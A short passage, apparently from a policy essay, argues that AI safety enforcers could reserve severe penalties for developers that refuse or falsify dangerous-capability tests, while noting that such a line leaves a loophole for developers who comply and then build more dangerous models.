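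Enforcers could also give developers less reason to hide bad results. If a bad result led only to better safeguards and a delay, as it did for Astra, enforcers could reserve the severe threat for developers that refused or falsified the test. A developer that turned evaluators away when it risked only a delay would struggle to explain why, and several governments could more easily agree to act against it. But the line would be incomplete, because a developer could take every test, admit that its model was Critical, install the required safeguards and then build a more dangerous model without crossing the line.
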